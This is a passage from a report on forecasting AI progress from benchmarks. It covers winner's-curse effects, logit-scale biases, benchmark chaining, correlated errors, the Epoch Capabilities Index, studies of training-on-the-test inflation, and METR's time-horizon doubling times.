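### More contenders for the top score

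The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. A frontier trend can therefore rise because more companies enter models, even if no company's models improve.

If models are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected top score rises by 0.97 standard errors when the number of models grows from two to ten. On a 500-task benchmark where every model's true score is 79%, that is 1.8 points. If this increase were spread evenly over two years, it would add 0.9 points a year to the slope of the trend in top scores, or 0.6 if the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5.

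The effect soon slows. Going from 10 contenders to 100 would add only about as much as going from two to 10. If the number of contenders stays steady and their errors are similar, the winner's curse raises all the records by about the same amount and adds nothing to the slope.

Real contenders differ in ability, so adding more of them also raises the best true score. If the contenders' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, going from two contenders to ten would raise the expected top score by 5.2 points. About 4.6 of those points would be real improvement in the best available model, and 0.6 would be luck. A forecaster of the frontier should count the 4.6 points as progress, but should not expect them to recur once companies stop entering the field.

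### Scores near the ceiling

Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to percentage scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tested this choice on frontier models with known training compute, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The S-shaped curve closely matched a more flexible one. This supports the shape over the range of existing scores, though other errors may still shift the curve.

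Inflating every score by the same number of points changes the slope of a fitted logistic curve, though it would not change the slope of a straight line. The logistic curve is linear in ln(p/(1−p)), which is measured in logits, and a one-point increase adds more logits near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 logits, while going from 90% to 94% adds 0.55. If true scores in three successive years are 50%, 70% and 90%, the slope is 1.10 logits a year. Adding 4 points to each score raises the slope to 1.30, which is 18% too steep.

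Random noise can bias such a fit too. If a model with a true score of 90% scores 85% half the time and 95% the other half, its average in points is right, but its average in logits is 2.34 instead of the 2.20 that corresponds to 90%. Grading errors cause a related problem when forecasters fit a curve to individual passes and failures. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* shows that errors in yes-or-no outcomes make the standard logistic fit inconsistent, so it does not converge on the right answer however much data there is.

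Faulty tasks that nobody can pass lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. If 16% of the tasks are impossible, roughly what OpenAI's audit suggested for SWE-bench Verified, a model that improves from passing 80% of the sound tasks to passing 95% goes from 67% to 80% on the whole benchmark. A forecaster who measures this gain in logits and assumes that the maximum score is 100% will see only 42% of the true improvement. They might then report that progress was slowing down when models were only running out of passable tasks.

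Contamination and saturation can leave a benchmark with few useful tasks well before scores reach the ceiling. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, much of the valid information in such a benchmark comes from the few tasks that are still hard and have not leaked. If all the leading models reliably solve the same 450 of 500 tasks, only the remaining 50 can distinguish between them.

### Replacing a saturated benchmark

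Once a benchmark saturates, forecasters usually continue the series with a harder one. They can use models tested on both to convert the scores:

new score = α + β × old score

If β is 1, the new scale is the old one shifted by a constant, so progress runs at the same rate on both. Otherwise, joining the two series without converting them to a common scale bends the trend where the test changed.

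Costa estimated β for two versions of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Across the seven models with results on both versions, β was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so two models one doubling apart on the old version were typically 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. Costa's method treats the old results as exact. Random error in them would flatten the fitted line, so the true β may be higher.

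A second comparison used six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. β was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in percentage points. The change of test therefore looks like a simple shift in logits but a 31% stretch in percentage points. The comparison is also rough because MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options.

Both estimates rest on very few models. Costa calculates that the estimates could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a β of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would require 23 to 31 models in common, unless researchers chose models that covered a wider range of ability.

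Even a perfect conversion between benchmarks can carry old inflation into the new series. Suppose a model with a true score of 40 gets 44 on an old, heavily trained-for benchmark and 40 on its fresh replacement. To line up the two, the forecaster adds 4 points to every score on the new benchmark. If inflation on the new benchmark also grows by 2 points a year, the joined series keeps rising by 12 points a year when capability rises by 10, so switching benchmarks has not corrected the slope.

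### Averaging many benchmarks

Forecasters can also combine many benchmarks and hope that the errors cancel. Sarma and colleagues write that confidence increases when several independent trend lines converge. The size of that increase depends on whether the errors are independent.

Suppose k benchmarks have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average error is

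σ²(1 + (k−1)r) / k

With n independent benchmarks it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of benchmarks:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

For 20 benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about 3.

| Benchmarks averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

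Adding more benchmarks of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent benchmarks can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. The formula applies to slopes as well as scores. If each benchmark's slope had a typical error of 2 points a year, averaging 20 benchmarks would reduce the error to 0.4 points if their errors were independent, but only to 1.2 points if the correlation were 0.3. If all 20 slopes were too steep by 2 points a year, the average would also be too steep by 2 points.

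Errors on different benchmarks are probably somewhat correlated, because developers train models on overlapping collections of web text that contain many public benchmarks, and a developer with a better harness can use it on several tests. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, however. The real value can't be read off a table of scores, because scores on different benchmarks also rise together as models become more capable, even if the errors are uncorrelated.

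Studies may also draw on fewer sources than they seem to. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit that were not just records of model releases, 52 came from METR's time horizon project. Sixteen sources contributed at least one result, but the results were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa's selection centred on time horizons and compute, and the wider literature may be more varied. Within that selection, an error in METR's tasks or method would affect most of the results at once.

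The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that two prominent trends may share an error of this sort. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both appear to have sped up in 2024, but their agreement may not confirm a real acceleration. Developers introduced models trained to reason at length at about the same time as researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If these tests separate strong models more sharply than the older ones did, the same gain in capability would produce a larger gain in score. METR's task set changes in a similar way, from very short software actions to longer tasks. The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive. A real acceleration caused by the reasoning models would look much the same.

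### The objection to the vertical axis

Lizka Vaintrob argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that, for most benchmarks, equal differences in the true score do not mean equal differences in capability. The argument so far rests on the assumption that they do. A typical benchmark is a varied collection of tasks, and a model's score is the share it completes. The designers' choice of tasks therefore determines how many points a given gain in capability adds.

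Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one, its score rises by 20 points, whether it has become much better at mathematics in general or has acquired one skill that 60 similar problems all required. Vaintrob therefore accepts benchmark scores as a loose ordering of models and a record of milestones, but advises against extrapolating trends from them. She makes exceptions for measures with natural units, such as time horizons or how much faster people work with AI help.

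The choice of scale can change the shape of a trend even when there is no noise, contamination or selective reporting. Exact scores of 50%, 70% and 90% in three successive years show a steady gain of 20 percentage points a year. In logits, the gains are 0.85 and then 1.35, so progress seems to accelerate, with the second gain about 60% larger than the first. We cannot tell from these scores which description is right.

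Combining benchmarks moves the problem without solving it. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that this function fixes the size of the steps. With α equal to 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% as three. Another curve might fit the scores as well and give different steps.

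Vaintrob is sceptical of averaging for another reason. She writes that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend could amount to "something like 3 data points, not 20". In the formula for the effective number, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3, though she offers the 3 as a guess.

One reader replied to Vaintrob that a line that has been straight so far often stays straight, even on a warped scale. This is a reasonable defence of score forecasts, but it gives less support to claims about capability, since scores can rise steadily without capability rising at a steady rate.

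Another reader proposed treating each benchmark as a set of contests between models and calculating chess-style ratings from the results. The difference between two models' ratings would then have a clear meaning because it would give the chance that one outscores the other. But the method discards the size of each win, and a model that nearly always outscores its rival may be only slightly better at the work.

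The objection matters less for questions that do not depend on the scale, such as when a model first passed 80%. That date is the same whether the forecaster plots percentages or logits. The predicted date of a future crossing does depend on the scale, because the forecaster has to assume that progress will be steady on one scale or another.

Averaging still makes the order of the models more reliable. With 20 benchmarks and an error correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is 58% of the error on a single benchmark. Averaging also reduces the effect of a gain confined to one benchmark. According to the otherwise skeptical essay on the missing y-axis, using other curves would probably change the details of the Epoch index but leave the broad trend much the same.

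An index that combines benchmarks can also track progress for longer than any one of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put models on a common scale even though no single benchmark covers all of them. They estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, which adds 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. They caution that this projection ignores what drives the trend, that progress could slow down, and that AI could speed up its own development. Averaging across benchmarks reduces the noise in the estimated growth rate, but if scores become increasingly inflated on all the benchmarks at once, that inflation still raises the estimate.

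## What tests on fitted trends have found

Score inflation changes the slope of a trend only if it grows or shrinks over time, so testing a trend requires comparing models from different dates. On two widely used benchmarks, most of the apparent progress at equal compute between 2023 and 2024 came from preparation for those benchmarks. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best available check found a gap equal to two or three months of progress, which may be due to chance.

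### Older and newer models at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined whether newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The study, whose first version dates from July 2024, covered 56 open base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. They have 70 million to 70 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

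The researchers divided the models at November 2023. From about that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to the pretraining text, or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. The team then fitted this equation to the scores:

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, c is the log compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast scores rise from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

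That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU (exam questions) and 19.1 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The newer models were trained about 11 months later on average, according to the dates listed in the study. The leads amount to roughly 8 and 21 points of apparent progress a year without any extra compute.

The researchers then gave every model the same preparation by fine-tuning it on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by double digits. The newer models had been better prepared before this fine-tuning, and that difference makes a fitted slope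 too steep.

### Was preparation really the cause?

Models with more compute still scored higher after equal fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning does not appear to have hidden real differences by pushing all the models towards the same ceiling. The relationship between compute and scores also became more regular. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. To check whether the settings had suited the older models better, the researchers repeated the MMLU comparison with the best of five learning rates for each newer model. The difference was still 0.5 points.

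They also tried to create the gap artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups received equal further fine-tuning, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

In another check, which needed no extra training, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried two question formats on MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). MMLU normally shows a model four possible answers and asks it to choose one. In the alternative format, the model is given only the question, and the tester records which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

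| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, answers hidden | Newer models' lead, answers shown | Lead after equal fine-tuning, answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models scored much higher on multiple-choice tests, but there is little sign that they had more knowledge. Contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement, because a model that had memorized the questions should have done better in both formats.

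The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because its problems have no answer options to hide. Practising on 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach an older model some real mathematics. The equal scores afterwards show that the newer models' advantage took little training to acquire, but part of it may still have been genuine skill.

### How much of the progress disappeared

Unequal preparation had also distorted the rankings. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed almost the same curve, and none was ahead at equal compute.

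The researchers drew the curve of the best score at each level of compute, first for the older models only and then for all models. The area between the two curves shows how much the newer models improved on the older models' best scores. Fine-tuning all the models equally shrank this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, a drop of more than four-fifths on both.

This finding concerns progress at a fixed amount of compute. Developers also spend more compute on each generation of models, and the gains from that remained after the adjustment. A plot of the best score against date combines both kinds of gain, so the error in its slope would be proportionally smaller. The comparison also misses some real progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after similar training compute, but it has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

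Training methods have changed greatly since 2024, and some newer gains hold up better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used reinforcement learning at test time to make models equally familiar with the task. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had shown an average gain of 27% over the base model, but the gain almost vanished after this step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept its advantage. A forecaster therefore can't correct for task familiarity by reducing every new model's gain by the same percentage.

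### A compute curve tested on later models

Most people use post-trained models, so a trend in base models may not describe what they get. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) covers thousands of post-trained models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tests whether a curve fitted to one generation of models still describes the next.

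They estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed:

score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the logarithm of compute, σ is the logistic function, and y₀ and L set the floor and the height of the curve. The fitting procedure penalizes a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. Unlike the top score, this boundary does not tend to rise just because more people submit models.

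The researchers sorted the models into four periods: up to June 2024, the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and the first quarter of 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. The difference between that share and the intended 98% is the coverage error. On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the error stayed within 2 percentage points.

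That margin is less strict than it sounds. The error can never exceed +2 points, because no more than 100% of models can fall below the curve. An error of −2 points means 4% of models score above the curve, twice as many as intended. The curve did better than a flat line that ignored compute, with a typical error of 2.2 points rather than 3.6, averaged over the benchmarks and periods. The test covered only one period ahead and only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for models several times larger.

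New models beat the old curve more often than expected on the hardest MATH problems, especially in the earliest comparison, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On both benchmarks, base models scored well below the post-trained boundary, so post-training had more room to raise scores. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, base models were already close to that boundary.

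Better post-training may have made models more capable at mathematics, or it may have prepared them more thoroughly for this type of problem. A coverage test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both put new models above the old curve. A stable curve does not rule out inflated scores either, because the curve would stay too high if developers had already prepared their models heavily for these benchmarks by mid-2024 and did the same in 2025.

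Zhang, Jin and colleagues also checked whether leaked problems had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. They found no clear evidence of such contamination, but a model could still have gained from practising on older competition problems.

### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with regularly updated data and a different numerical scale. The method represents a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. It estimates all three together. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

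An invented example shows how this connects models that never took the same test. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a new benchmark also has a slope of 1.

1. Model A scores 73% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 1.
2. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. Model B scores only 27% on the new benchmark. This is the score of a model one unit below the difficulty, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3.
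4. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3, two units above Model A.

With real data, the fit also has to estimate the slopes, and the scores never agree perfectly. The program finds the best values by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme ones.

The scale needs an anchor because many sets of numbers would predict the same scores. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Choosing other benchmarks as anchors made little difference to the results.

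The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep the benchmarks well connected, the team left out models with scores on three or fewer. They also excluded harnesses built for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the earlier problems with scores remain. Many results came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several results from different settings, the team kept the highest. This adds a selection effect, which would make the trend slightly too steep if testers tried more settings on newer models.

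### How steady the index's trend is

Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In 100 repeats of the whole fit, each with some of the benchmarks dropped at random, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

The trend therefore does not depend on any small group of benchmarks. But removing benchmarks cannot reveal inflation that affects most of them, because scores on the remaining ones are inflated too.

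The choice of period affects the fitted rate more than the choice of benchmarks does. The main analysis starts in 2023, and including the sparse data back to 2019 lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year. When the researchers allowed the slope to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024, with a rate of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. However, their detection method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

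The published index was growing by 15.5 points a year when Ajeya Cotra used it for her 2026 forecasts. If that pace corresponds to the faster rate of 0.69 units a year, one unit equals about 22 points on the published scale. Over three years, the faster rate adds 2.07 units, compared with 1.65 at the slower rate.

The problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found could affect part of this trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed the same, though the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute this rise to better algorithms, but better preparation for the tests would look identical in their data. The share that comes from preparation is unknown, and results from two benchmarks in 2024 are a poor basis for estimating it across 38.

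### Benchmarks that laboratories report

Ho and colleagues tested for preparation by comparing two groups of benchmarks. If developers train towards certain tests or publish only their best results, their models should look more capable on those tests than on others. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Label a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading AI companies has publicly reported a score on it at least once.
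2. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so this makes the groups more alike.
3. Take the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with results for the most models.
4. Estimate every model's capability from each group separately. Both estimates need the same anchor, so put one benchmark in both groups, then repeat with each of the others as the anchor.
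5. Average the differences between the two estimates.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap each time. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large under random splitting, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence that developers optimized for benchmarks or reported results selectively.

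The gap equals 2.6 months of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year, or about two months at the post-2024 rate. On the published index it would be roughly 2.7 points. This is small next to a trend that has run for years, and it is the best evidence so far that the index's growth is not mainly an artefact of preparation. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, funded the study and employs two of its five authors.)

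The test's non-significant result does not rule out an effect, especially with only 19 benchmarks. The average p-value was 0.22. If the gaps from random splits are roughly normal, the observed gap is only about one standard error, and the data would also be compatible with a true gap of 0.3 or 0.4 units, equivalent to five to seven months of progress at the recent rate.

The labels are also crude, because a single mention by one company puts a benchmark in the reported group even if every other developer ignored it. Companies may prepare for benchmarks they do not report, and practice on one programming test can help with another. If preparation raises scores in both groups, the gap between them will be smaller than the full effect of preparation. The gap could also arise without preparation, because the groups test different skills. The unreported benchmarks include computer games and image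 puzzles, which may be harder for current models.

Most importantly for forecasters, the test measures the average gap, not how the gap changed over time. An average of 0.12 units could mean that every model had the same gap, which would not affect the trend's slope. It could also mean that the gap grew steadily from zero to 0.24 over two years, if the models are spread evenly over that time. Capability on the reported benchmarks would then appear to rise 0.12 units a year too fast, about a sixth of the post-2024 rate. Plotting each model's gap against its release date would show which is closer to the truth, but the study reports only the average.

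### What the gap means for task length

A gap in capability units is hard to picture, so Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into time horizons. Using models with published time horizons from the research organisation METR, they fitted

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. With this formula, an increase of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon double about every four months.

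Because the conversion is exponential, small errors in estimated capability become large errors in task length. Overestimating capability by 0.12 units multiplies the implied horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.12), or 1.56. A model that can handle two-hour tasks would appear to handle tasks just over three hours long.

The 56% error applies only to a model with more inflation than those used to fit the formula. If all the models had the same extra 0.12 units of inflation, the formula's constant would absorb it and the implied horizons would be correct. But if inflation kept rising by 0.12 units a year after the fit, the implied horizon three years later would be 3.8 times too long.

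### Who leads, and by how many months

News reports and policy papers often say that one company or country is a certain number of months ahead. Dividing the gap between two models' scores on an index by the yearly rate of progress gives an estimate of this lead. But the leading models are so close together that small errors in their scores can greatly change the result. In Ho and colleagues' data, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or three and a half months of progress at the post-2024 rate.

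The next table uses their capability estimates from 2025. The last column shows the result if GPT-5's estimate were inflated by 0.12 units more than the other model's.

| Model | Estimated capability | Months behind GPT-5 | Months behind if GPT-5 has 0.12 units of extra inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
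| o3-mini | 2.29 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

If GPT-5 had the extra inflation, its lead over Grok 4 would shrink from more than two months to about ten days. If Grok 4 had it instead, the lead would grow to four and a half months. The 0.12 figure is an average over all the models, and the study does not show how much individual models differ from it.

An error of 0.12 units in GPT-5's score would affect the long-term trend far less than GPT-5's lead over Grok 4. Capability rose by 1.05 units from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Lowering only GPT-5's score by 0.12 units would reduce that rise by 11%, but it would reduce the lead over Grok 4 by 86%.

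The conversion rate is also uncertain. At 0.55 units a year instead of 0.69, GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 is 3.1 months instead of 2.4. The rate changes the estimated length of the lead, but not which model is ahead.

### Whether capability is one number

All of these calculations assume that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it is not literally true. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their capability estimates predicted, and on GeoBench, which uses images, several did worse. Claude Opus 4 is near the bottom of the table above, but someone who needs help with programming might reasonably rank it higher.

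Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics that is typical of Claude models.

If skills improve at different speeds, the index's growth rate depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues say the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the results without adding any questions.

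Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast the price of AI of a given quality is falling. He concluded that the data were insufficient to tell whether capability has one dimension or several. Testing this would involve removing the effect of general capability and checking whether the remaining differences form groups, but too few models have been scored on the same benchmarks for this to work. Model rankings on pairs of the main benchmarks usually agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.81. Agreement was weakest between GSM8K and older tests of knowledge, which may mean that mathematics is partly a separate skill.

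Zhu's scale had a correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch index across 504 models, but he notes that almost any competent measure would do well on such a check. In a stricter comparison, which used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, the median correlation with his scale was 0.73, and the correlation on chess puzzles was only 0.10.

Zhu also tested how much his results depended on suspect benchmarks. His scale relies on ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones. He could test nine of them for changes over time, and six gave different results for models of similar capability released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

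He then removed the six and fitted the scale again. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the estimated annual fall in the price of AI of a given quality shrank from 59% to 32% when he treated each capability estimate as exact. The method he had chosen in advance, which allows for uncertainty in those estimates, showed a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, which could be due to chance.

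The price estimate changed because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Without the six benchmarks, the same difference in capability corresponded to a much smaller difference in price. The average capability of the models on sale still rose by about the same amount, 1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48. This does not prove that the capability trend was sound, because measuring in standard deviations hides any stretching of the whole scale. Zhu chose the six benchmarks using the same data, so the result shows how heavily the price estimate depends on them but is not independent evidence that they were contaminated.

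## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

Many errors in leaderboard scores arise because developers choose what to submit and which results to report. The research organisation METR avoids some of these errors by measuring models' time horizons on its own tasks. The growth rate of these horizons is fairly robust to changes in method, but the latest values are not, and forecasts depend heavily on which years of data they use.

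### From human working times to a doubling time

METR describes the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and in a March 2026 post by METR (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. It works as follows:

1. Collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. The current suite has 228.
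2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If there are no successful times, a researcher usually estimates the length.
3. Run the model on every task several times, typically six to eight.
4. Fit a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
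5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon.
6. Plot the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 is

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose the hypothetical model Heron has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. It then completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time and eight-hour tasks 20% of the time. With a β of 0.6, its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes.

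The horizon measures task difficulty, and an AI agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR originally estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

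### What changes when one evaluator runs the tests

A developer cannot submit 27 variants of a model to METR's chart and keep only the best result. METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR is willing to vouch for the number. But the chart is incomplete, because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform risk assessments. In mid-2026, the models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

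METR also controls the harness, picking a suitable one for each model by trying the model on a small set of development tasks before the main test. When METR replaced its evaluation software in January 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old system, where GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes, compared with 6.0 minutes in the new one. METR also ran three models on the updated tasks in both systems, and each model's horizon differed by three minutes or less between the two.

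Most of the 228 tasks are private, which makes direct contamination less likely, but 34 have public statements and solutions. Leaving these out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes mainly from removing RE-Bench, whose five machine-learning tasks are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus had memorized RE-Bench. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can change one estimate.

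Keeping test tasks secret does not stop developers from training on similar ones. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily on programming problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, and METR's tasks are like this. If that training has intensified each year and helps less with other work, the time horizon will grow faster than the capability it is meant to measure.

The winner's curse is also still a problem, because METR's trend follows the models that set records, and luck is more likely to have inflated their results. If luck inflated every record by the same percentage, the doubling time would not change. For the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence intervals ran from about half the estimated task length to about double it, so luck could have inflated both estimates by similar percentages. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further upwards.

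### Three doubling times from the same chart

In its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and gave doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table shows how long a 12-hour horizon would become if each trend continued for two years.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | A 12-hour horizon after two years |
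|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 158 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 574 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 3,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, those horizons are about four weeks, 14 weeks and 91 weeks of work, so the choice of starting year changes the two-year forecast by a factor of 23. Statistical error within one period has a smaller effect. For models since 2023, the 95% confidence interval on the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which changes the same forecast by a factor of about five.

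None of the three starting years is clearly right. The longest period has the most data, but it averages over any real change of pace, such as one caused by the reasoning models of 2024. The shortest period could capture that change, but it includes few models. Also, a forecaster who starts the line where the chart seems to bend is likely to find acceleration even if the bend is due to chance.

The table also shows a slope error caused by the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early values and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The two fits used slightly different sets of models, which may explain some of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty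 and regards the new suite as better overall. The doubling time since 2019 did not change, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

### How much the latest values depend on the analysis

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on large values of β had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If horizons double every four months, growth makes up a 20% cut (0.32 doublings) in about 1.3 months. January's doubling times predate the correction, which would change them only slightly. At that pace, horizons double nine times in three years, and losing 0.32 of those doublings would lower the growth rate by about 4%.

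The shape of the curve matters more. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models sometimes do. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by rescoring Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

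METR compared the curves by fitting each one without a given family of related tasks and then predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

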